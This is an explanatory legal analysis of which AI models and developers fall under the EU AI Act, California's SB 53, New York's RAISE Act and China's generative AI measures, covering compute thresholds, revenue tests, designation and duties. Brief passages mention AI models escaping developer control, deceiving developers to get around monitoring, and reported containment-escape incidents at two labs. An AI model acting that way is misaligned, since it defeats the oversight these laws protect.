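# Which AI models and developers must be tested: scope triggers in EU, Californian, New York and Chinese law

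## What is a scope trigger, and what duties follow from it?

Frontier AI laws impose testing and reporting duties on the developers of some AI models, usually the largest or most capable. A scope trigger is the legal test for whether a model, developer or service falls under such duties. These tests differ widely across four laws: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027) and China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services.

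A model can be covered by one of these laws but not the other three. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a chatbot model and sells access to it in Europe and the United States, but not in China. EU law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk" because its training took more than 10^25 operations. This puts it in a stricter class, so the company must evaluate the model and reduce its risks. California and New York set their threshold at 10^26, so the company has no duties under either statute, however much it earns. The Chinese rules do not apply because nobody offers the model to the public in mainland China. Now suppose a much smaller model, trained with 10^22 operations, powers a popular chat app in Shanghai. It is below every compute threshold in the European and American laws, yet its operator may well have to complete a security assessment and a filing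 with the Chinese authorities.

### Foundation models and training compute

The European and American laws start from a type of model. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. New York uses the same words in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026). The EU's term is "general-purpose AI model", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as a model that displays significant generality and can competently perform many distinct tasks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, treats the two terms as synonyms. They cover a language model that drafts letters and writes code, but not a spam filter.

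Training such a model means adjusting its numerical parameters, often billions of them, through a very long series of arithmetic operations. A single operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as an addition or a multiplication, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of operations. FLOP *per second* measures a chip's speed, and these laws don't use it. California and New York count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, and each jurisdiction has its own rules on which parts of development count toward the total.

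According to *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language. The Commission's guidelines also include image and video generators. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and California and New York classify a foundation model as a "frontier model" above 10^26 FLOP.

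The thresholds are further apart than they look when written as exponents. The EU's upper threshold (10^25 operations) is a hundred times its lower one (10^23), and the American threshold (10^26) is ten times higher again. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would pass 10^23 in under three hours, 10^25 in about twelve days and 10^26 in nearly four months. Real clusters run well below their full rate, so they take longer, but the ratios stay the same.

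### Four kinds of trigger

Training compute is the most common trigger for frontier models. It appeals to lawmakers largely because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, developers can estimate it before training starts, since they need the figure for their own budgets. A company that knows in advance that a law will cover its model can prepare, and a legislature can attach duties to the training itself. Lawmakers use compute as a proxy for capability, for the risk of misuse, or for the harm a model might do once it is widely used.

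Money can serve as a trigger in two ways. The first is through training cost. SB 1047, the Californian bill that preceded SB 53, had a threshold of $100 million. The original RAISE Act, according to a client alert on JD Supra, a site where law firms publish legal updates, combined the 10^26 compute threshold with a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model, if their compute cost exceeded $5 million. None of these cost tests is law today. The second is through the developer's revenue, which both states now use. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue test applies only to developers already above the compute threshold, and the large ones have the heaviest duties. A bank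 that earns billions but trains no frontier model has no duties under either statute.

SB 53's opening findings show the purpose of its revenue test. The legislature wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also conceded that those companies' foundation models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that California may then need more legislation. The revenue test therefore reflects a judgement about which companies can bear the burden of regulation, and only loosely reflects which models are dangerous.

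Capability is the trigger closest to what lawmakers fear. The EU's basic definition of its stricter class covers models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. That bar rises as the best models improve. The drawback is that a developer can't measure a model's capabilities until the model exists.

China's basic trigger is the service provided, regardless of the model's size or the cost of building it. Article 2 of the Measures, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), covers anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It does not cover a company that develops a model and uses it only internally, or a university that studies one.

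Bommasani and colleagues group thresholds differently, by whether they measure the developer, the cost of the model (where they put compute), the model itself or its impact on the public. The Chinese trigger is closest to their impact group but fits awkwardly, because their example of an impact threshold is a number of users and Article 2 contains no number.

### Fixed rules, presumptions and decisions

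Two laws can use the same kind of measurement but give it different legal force. In California and New York, the compute threshold is a fixed rule. A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model, even if its developer proves it harmless. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside the definition, even if it outperforms every model above the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that only the legislature can adopt a change.

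The EU's 10^25 threshold creates a rebuttable presumption. Under the current wording of the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model above the threshold "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities". A provider, the EU's term for the company that develops a model and places it on the market under its own name, may contest the classification. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider must then show from the model's capabilities that it presents no systemic risk. This shifts the burden of proof to the provider, so the Commission does not have to establish that a model above the threshold is dangerous before the duties apply. The presumption does not cover models below the threshold, but that is not a finding that they are safe.

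Article 51 also lets the Commission designate a particular model as a systemic-risk model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, even if the model is below the 10^25 compute threshold. This power can cover models that the threshold misses, but it has no effect until the Commission uses it, and a developer cannot tell from its compute alone whether its model will be designated.

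China's rules are harder to classify. It will usually be clear whether a service reaches the mainland public, but the security assessment also depends on whether the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures' list of definitions explains neither phrase, so although this test is written as a rule, its application must depend a good deal on how the regulator interprets it.

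### What the covered companies must do

| Law | Who bears the main duties | What they must do | What the assessment concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of systemic-risk models | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure | Public health, safety, security, fundamental rights, society as a whole |
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of risk assessments, report incidents within 15 days | Catastrophic risk |
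| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | As in California, but report incidents within 72 hours and file a disclosure statement | Catastrophic risk |
| China, Interim Measures | Providers of public services that meet the public-opinion test | Carry out a security assessment and file the algorithm | Mostly content |

Only the EU's duty is a direct order to test a model for dangerous capabilities, though people often call the others testing duties too. *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. The European Commission's *Recital 114* adds that the evaluations are due in particular before the model first goes on the market, and that the testers may be the provider's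 own staff or independent outsiders. The standards for these protocols and tools are still missing. By October 2026, according to the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. The Commission points providers to a voluntary code of practice instead.

California requires a large frontier developer to write and publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer must comply with that framework and, when it releases a new frontier model, publish summaries of its assessments and their results. The law itself prescribes no test, so the duty to test depends on what the developer's framework says. On the face of the text, a developer that promises little in its framework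 has little to comply with. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes this approach as "structured transparency", which seems right.

California and New York both define "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The EU's concept of systemic risk is much wider and includes harm to fundamental rights.

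A frontier developer with $500 million of revenue or less has lighter duties in California. It must still report critical safety incidents and publish a short report when it releases a frontier model, but the report need only give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The statute requires only large frontier developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, although the Future of Privacy Forum says this duty applies to all frontier developers. A smaller company could therefore release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without publishing any assessment of its dangers.

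New York's final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, closely follows California's but adds some stricter requirements. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement naming their major owners and pay a share of the state's costs of administering the act.

The assessment in China covers different matters. Article 4 of the Measures obliges providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bars content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes ethnic hatred, or is obscene or false and harmful. It also covers discrimination, intellectual property, privacy and the accuracy of the service's output. Article 4 does not address a model's ability to help design a weapon or evade its developer's control, so a chatbot could satisfy the Measures without anyone having examined those abilities.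 SB 53, in turn, does not require anyone to examine a model's political output.

The penalties also differ widely. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Chinese regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

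### How the laws arrived

China's regulators moved first, issuing the Interim Measures in July 2023, which took effect on 15 August. Later that year, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report to the federal government above a threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump has since revoked the order, but the Californian and New York statutes use the same number.

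The EU published its AI Act on 12 July 2024. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. In May 2026 the EU's legislators amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The consolidated text of July 2026 still has the 10^25 threshold, which the Commission lists as under review.

In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. SB 53 came into force in January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with the legislature, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the amendment aligned some key definitions with California's. Much of the earlier commentary, including comparisons from 2025, describes a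 version of the New York law that the legislature repealed before it took effect. That version had a $100 million cost test, a ban on deploying models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and fines of up to $30 million.

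## How does a model come to be classed as a systemic risk in the EU?

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act classes a general-purpose AI model as a systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 sets out when a provider must tell the Commission about a model, how the provider can object, and how it can later ask the Commission to lift a designation.

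The two articles are short, and most of the practical detail is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, issued on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so they are the best available guide to how it will treat a particular model.

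### High-impact capabilities

Article 51 requires an evaluation of capabilities with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". A benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which developers score their models. In the July 2026 text on the European Commission's website, the article does not specify a benchmark or a score. The Commission can specify these through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, but it had not done so when it issued the guidelines. According to the European Commission (2025), its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, ran a pool of experts from September 2024 to June 2025 to develop practical methods for deciding when a model might pose systemic risks. This work produced six reports.

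For now, classification depends almost entirely on training compute. *Recital 111* of the Act's explanatory preamble, reproduced by the European Commission, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", given the state of the art when the Act entered into force. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers from December 2024, puts the cost of a training run at the threshold at tens of millions of euros. It adds that only "a handful of companies" were then developing systemic-risk models, and that this might change.

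The presumption is a shortcut to the legal test and does not replace it. Suppose a developer with unusually good algorithms and data uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that matches the best in the world. This is already a systemic-risk model on the wording of Article 51, and under the guidelines the duties start as soon as a model has high-impact capabilities. But the guidelines limit the duty to notify the Commission to models that cross a compute threshold (a separate threshold applies to companies that modify someone else's model). The developer could therefore have to evaluate the model's risks without having to tell the Commission that the model exists. In practice, nobody is likely to enforce these duties until the Commission designates the model.

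### Notifying the Commission

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after its model meets the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will, so the deadline can fall well before training ends. Companies have to reserve computing resources for a large run in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main run starts. If a company estimates on 1 March that its next model will take 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, it must notify by 15 March, even if the run starts in April and ends in the autumn. A company whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute during and after training, since more training of the same model may take the total past 10^25 FLOP.

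The notification can be brief, but it must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page that accompanies the full guidelines, directs providers to send the notification through EU SEND, a secure platform for documents.

Classification relies on providers to calculate their training compute honestly. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers. They argue that the EU should build the capacity to check claims about compute use and evaluation results, because the most demanding duties depend on providers' self-declarations. This seems right about notification. The Commission can designate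 a model that its provider failed to notify, and can fine the provider, but only after someone discovers the model.

A provider gains little in law by not notifying the Commission of a model that meets the condition in Article 51. If the Commission later designates the model, the provider's duties count from the moment the model met that condition, so the provider may have been in breach for months by the time of the decision.

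### Contesting the classification

A provider that thinks its model should not be classed as a systemic risk can send its arguments with the notification. It must show that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.

The more promising argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to such capabilities, so a model without them cannot pose it. Suppose a company uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model, but its methods are inefficient and the model scores well below the leading ones. The company should submit its benchmark results or, if it has not finished training, a forecast of them. It can base the forecast on a scaling analysis, in which it trains a series of smaller models, measures how their scores rise with compute, and extends the curve to the full-sized model. The Commission also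 strongly advises providers to include anything else that bears on capability, such as the number of parameters and training examples, how they selected their data, the tools the model will use, and its context length (how much text it can take in at once).

The company's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question, and the Commission will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A company whose model used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has a chance of succeeding, but at 2 × 10^26 FLOP it would need to show extraordinarily poor benchmark results.

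A provider can instead concede the capabilities and argue that the model still poses no systemic risk. The Commission does not accept safety mitigations, whether in place or planned, as a reason to take a model out of the class. If a developer trains its model to refuse questions about nerve agents and filters the output for anything that slips through, the Commission still considers the model to pose the risk. The refusals and filters count only toward the developer's duty to reduce that risk. The guidelines give no example of an argument that would succeed on this ground.

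This strictness makes sense because mitigations can fail, and a developer can weaken or remove them. If mitigations took a model out of the class, the developer would no longer be legally required to keep checking that they work.

A provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its objection, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its reply and give it access to the file. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must still notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or its information proves substantially incomplete or wrong, and the Commission may reverse its decision. It may also designate the model later.

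### A moving standard

The phrase "most advanced" in the definition of high-impact capabilities has no fixed meaning. The European Commission expects the level to change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve", and when a provider contests a classification, it asks whether the model was among the most advanced at the time of notification. A model that would meet the standard one year might not meet it two years later, but the compute threshold stays at 10^25 floating-point operations until the Commission amends it. As the best models exceed that threshold by a wider margin, more ordinary models will cross it, and their providers will have stronger grounds to contest classification.

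*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes a "moving target problem" here, in which former frontier models lose their classification when new models appear, even though neither their risks nor the way people use them have changed. The paper adds that when progress stalls, it becomes unclear which models are the "most advanced".

Losing the classification looks difficult, at least for models above the threshold. A model's training compute never falls, so the presumption continues to apply, and Article 52 provides for arguments against it only at the time of notification. The Act has a reassessment procedure for designated models but no explicit one for models classified through the presumption. Such a model may well keep its classification long after better models have appeared.

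### Are high-impact capabilities enough?

Hacker and colleagues also read Article 51 differently from the Commission. The article introduces its two conditions with the words "any of the following", which suggests that a model with high-impact capabilities is in the class automatically. Hacker and colleagues consider this too broad, because it would cover any of the most advanced models, even one that could not cause systemic harm because it had, for example, near-perfect guardrails. They argue that a model belongs in the class only if it also meets three requirements, which they draw from the Act's separate definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65): the risk must be significant, for instance for public health or fundamental rights; it must be specific to high-impact capabilities; and it must be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that build on the model.

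The Commission agrees that a very capable model may pose no systemic risk, since Article 52 lets a provider argue this. The disagreement is about whether capabilities alone are enough to put a model in the class. The Commission says they are, and that the provider must then argue for the model's exclusion. If systemic risk were also part of the test, the Commission might have to prove it for each model, because the presumption in Article 51 covers only capabilities.

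The Commission's reading seems stronger. Under recital 111, a model that crosses the threshold is presumed to be one "with systemic risks", which goes further than the article. The word "exceptionally" in Article 52 also suggests that the legislators expected capable models to be in the class unless their providers showed otherwise. The argument in the guardrails example cannot succeed under the guidelines. The Court of Justice could still adopt the other reading, since the guidelines do not bind it.

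It is also unclear when a risk is "specific" to high-impact capabilities. A strict reading would exclude almost everything, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. A loose reading would include any harm that advanced models can cause, even false statements of fact. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open reading but settle on a middle one, under which a risk counts if the most advanced models make it significantly greater. For example, help with biological weapons counts if a frontier model gives an attacker much more help than an older model would.

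They object that this leaves out serious harms that are no worse with frontier models, such as sexualised fake images made with non-frontier image models. They would prefer the Act to define systemic risk without reference to the frontier, and then state openly, as a policy choice, which models bear the duties. That would make little difference to a provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but it could affect designation considerably.

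### Designation under Annex XIII

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. In either case, it must take account of the seven criteria in Annex XIII to the Act (reproduced in full at artificialintelligenceact.eu).

| Criterion in Annex XIII | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Capability, indirectly |
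| (b) Quality or size of the data set | Capability, indirectly |
| (c) Training compute, or the estimated cost, time or energy use of training | Capability, indirectly |
| (d) Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | Capability, indirectly |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, ability to learn new tasks and access to tools | Capability, directly |
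| (f) Impact on the internal market through reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Reach |
| (g) Number of registered end users | Reach |

The annex gives no weights for its criteria, and recital 111 calls for an overall assessment, so the European Commission has wide discretion. The Commission wrote, in answer to a question about AI agents (systems that act on their environment to carry out tasks), that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A fairly small model that works through long tasks on its own might therefore be a candidate for designation, even if its compute is far below the threshold.

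A model that reaches 10,000 business users is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market, but that is one criterion among seven and does not by itself class the model as a systemic risk. Reach matters much more under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Hacker and colleagues explain that a platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU qualifies for that law's systemic-risk duties because of its user numbers.

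It is less clear whether the Commission could designate an AI model for its reach alone, such as an older model, well behind the frontier, on which 15,000 European companies run their customer service. Article 51 allows designation for capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to high-impact capabilities, and recital 111 treats significant market impact through reach as an alternative to capability. Both suggest that the Commission could designate such a model. But the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, which suggests that it could not, and Hacker and colleagues think Annex XIII remains closely connected to that definition. The Act does not resolve this conflict, and a provider will probably have to challenge a designation in court to settle it.

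If the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, the provider's duties start when it learns of the decision. After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment, but it must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. New evidence that the model has fallen well behind the most advanced models would presumably qualify, but a better version of the original argument would not. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

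### Open-weight models lose their exemption

Some developers publish their models' parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download and run them. The AI Act exempts some of these open-weight providers from drawing up the technical documentation that other providers keep for the authorities and for companies that build on their models. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence, must not monetise it, and must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. An exempt provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

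This exemption does not extend to systemic-risk models. A company could publish a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and skip the documentation, but it would have to produce it for a successor trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and also meet all the duties in Article 55. Designating a model as a systemic risk also removes the exemption, even if the model's weights have been public for a year.

Some of the Article 55 duties are poorly suited to models with published weights. The European Commission expects providers to assess and reduce risks continuously throughout a model's life. But a developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded or stop people from removing the safeguards, so it has to take most of the available steps to reduce risk before publishing the weights.

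### What the Commission has done so far

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. The article sets no deadline, and as of early December 2026 the Commission does not appear to have published the list, the number of notifications it has received, or the outcome of any challenge to a classification.

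There is no official sign of a designation either. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a press release of 30 July, mentions none. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from 25 November, mentions no designation or qualified alert. The panel could not have sent an alert before June 2026, because the Commission had not yet appointed its members. The class may still contain models, because the companies that train the largest ones should cross the threshold and notify the Commission without any decision on its part.

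Enforcement has nevertheless begun. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information to their providers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office asked those with systemic-risk models additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The Office must therefore have a working view of which providers have such models, though it has not published one.

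The Commission has since sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests about incidents in which their models escaped containment. The scientific panel contributed questions, and the Commission asked whether the incidents affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. These questions concern core obligations under Article 55, but in describing them the Commission did not name the models or state how they came to be classed as systemic risks. In September, it had already declined to say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

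The transition rules make it even harder for outsiders to judge a model's status, because providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. An older model can therefore be above the threshold before its provider has to meet the duties. Until the list appears, a company that wants to know whether the model it builds on is in the class has to ask the developer or estimate the training compute itself.

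## Which developers do California and New York cover?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover developers of foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and both put the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million of annual revenue. California's legislators dropped an earlier training-cost test after the governor vetoed it, then switched to a revenue test and raised its threshold fivefold in under two months. New York enacted a cost test in December 2025 and repealed it in March 2026.

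### The definitions in SB 53

SB 53's scope depends on four definitions, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces in full.

| Term | Definition in SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Foundation model | An AI model with all of these features: training on a broad data set, a design for general output, and adaptability to a wide range of distinctive tasks |
| Frontier model | A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations |
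| Frontier developer | A person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model, using or intending to use enough computing power to pass the threshold |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer whose annual gross revenues, added to those of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year |

A system that only predicts protein structures would probably not be a foundation model, however much compute its training used. For foundation models, the compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification.

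Once a training run starts, the computing power a developer plans to use for it counts, as well as what it has already used. A company that starts a run of 3 × 10^26 operations on 1 March is a frontier developer from that day, although the run won't pass 10^26 until it is a third complete. The status does not expire. A company that trained one frontier model in 2025 and only small ones since is still a frontier developer, though it may have few obligations until it releases another frontier model.

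The revenue test uses gross revenue, which is income before costs. A laboratory with $600 million in sales is therefore a large frontier developer even if it loses $3 billion. Investment is not revenue, so a laboratory that has raised $2 billion but sold almost nothing does not qualify. The revenue need not come from AI or from California, so a car maker with $20 billion in sales would be a large frontier developer from the day it began training a frontier model.

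An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. If the car maker put its AI project into a new subsidiary with no sales, the subsidiary would still count as large. It is less clear whether a minority investor is an affiliate, because SB 53's definitions don't specify how big a stake amounts to control. This could matter for a laboratory that depends on money from a much larger technology company.

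Because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a fast-growing developer takes on the heavier duties late. If its revenue is $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer only on 1 January 2028.

A developer's size determines how heavy its duties are, but the main duties apply only to its frontier models. If a company sells a flagship model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations and a cheaper one trained with 3 × 10^25, its safety framework and release reports need to cover only the flagship.

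### The duties of each tier

The table below lists the duties in California and New York. The California entries follow *SB 53*, a September 2025 analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The New York entries follow the final text of that state's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
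|---|---|---|
| Releasing a frontier model | Publish a report giving the developer's website and a way to contact it, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one; review it yearly; publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
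| Use inside the company | No duty | Send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York), and within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Nothing further |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Make none about compliance with the framework |
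| Employees (California only) | Do not retaliate against safety staff who report dangers | Run an anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Registration (New York only) | No duty | File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's costs |

The most substantial duty for smaller frontier developers is to report critical safety incidents, and it is narrow. Three of the four kinds of incident involve harm that has already happened: death or injury resulting from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If thieves copied the weights of a small company's frontier model and nobody was hurt, the company would not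 have to report the theft under either law. An earlier draft of SB 53 counted any unauthorised access to the weights.

### From training cost to revenue in California

SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, applied to models that used 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The developer's income did not matter, so a start-up that spent $120 million of its investors' money training such a model would have had the same duties as Google.

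In his veto message on SB 1047, quoted in the committee's September analysis, Newsom objected that a law limited to the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system would be deployed in a high-risk setting. SB 53, which he signed a year later, does little about either objection. It still starts at 10^26 operations, and a model's scope status doesn't depend on the setting in which it is used. The duties changed more. SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and required developers to build in a full shutdown, whereas SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. A crude trigger does less damage when the duties are light, which may be part of why the compute trigger survived.

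When SB 53 reached the Assembly's privacy committee in July 2025, it applied to any "large developer", regardless of revenue. According to the committee's analysis, this meant anyone who had trained, or begun to train, at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The committee added a second condition, annual revenue above $100 million, to avoid "over-burdening smaller startups". Developers had to meet both conditions, so a company with such a model but only $60 million of annual revenue would have had no duties under the amended bill.

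The July version also covered more models. Once a company qualified as a large developer, it had to publish a safety protocol and release reports for its foundation models, including those below 10^26 operations. It could exclude some models from the protocol on the ground that they posed no material catastrophic risk, but it had to describe how it did so.

Amendments in early September raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and removed models below the compute threshold from the bill's scope. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists both among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups, including the state's chamber of commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it. Anthropic, one of the companies it would cover, supported it. The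 $500 million threshold therefore seems to have come more from bargaining than from an estimate of compliance costs.

The same amendments also extended the law by creating the lighter tier. Frontier developers with less than $100 million of revenue, which previously had no duties, were given light ones, and those with between $100 million and $500 million had their full duties reduced to the same level. The committee said that better-resourced companies should bear the more stringent obligations while every frontier developer met a baseline.

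The biggest companies, whose revenue exceeds either figure, benefited more from the concession that removed smaller models. Under SB 53, a leading laboratory can now release a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations without publishing anything about its risks, even if the model outperforms the previous year's frontier models. Newsom warned about this kind of gap in his veto message.

### New York's first version

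The RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed on 19 December 2025 used a different test. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a "compute cost" above $100 million. This cost covered only the final training run, priced at the developer's reasonable assessment of average published US cloud computing rates when training began. Failed runs, experiments, salaries and data did not count. Companies that owned their chips had to use the same rates, even if their own computing was cheaper.

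How much the cost test narrowed the law's scope depended on the price of computing. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million, so a model just above the compute threshold would also pass the $100 million cost test. On a chip two and a half times as fast that costs $3 an hour, the same training costs about $83 million, and the model falls outside the law. As computing became cheaper, the act would have exempted more models above 10^26 operations. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, an online commentary on the bill, predicted that the real test would be whether a developer had spent $100 million, and falling prices would have made this prediction more accurate.

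The act also counted a distilled version of a frontier model as a frontier model if it had similar capabilities and its compute cost exceeded $5 million. But the act's duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. A start-up that spent $8 million distilling a competitor's model would have produced a frontier model without becoming a large developer. The clause would therefore have reached few companies that cheaply copied a competitor's best model, and would mainly have covered the small, cheap versions that leading laboratories make of their own models.

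The first version had no revenue test and no lighter tier. A developer either met the definition and had every duty, or had none.

Summaries of these tests are not always reliable. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the original act covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model, but that condition comes from an earlier version of the New York State Senate bill. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (July 2026) lists the $100 million cost test as part of New York law, although New York had repealed it four months earlier.

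### What the amendment kept

Hochul had signed the first version on condition that the legislature amend it, as the law firm Davis Polk (2026) explains. The March 2026 amendment repealed the whole article and replaced it with California's definitions, almost word for word. New York therefore also counts anyone who has begun to train a frontier model as a frontier developer, and it uses the same $500 million threshold for large frontier developers.

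New York has repealed both the cost test and the distillation clause. It now treats a distilled model like any other foundation model, so it is a frontier model only if its own training compute exceeds 10^26 operations. Most distilled models are likely to fall well below that, because developers make them to be smaller and cheaper. The repeal removes the leading laboratories' small models from the law's scope, as the September amendments did in California.

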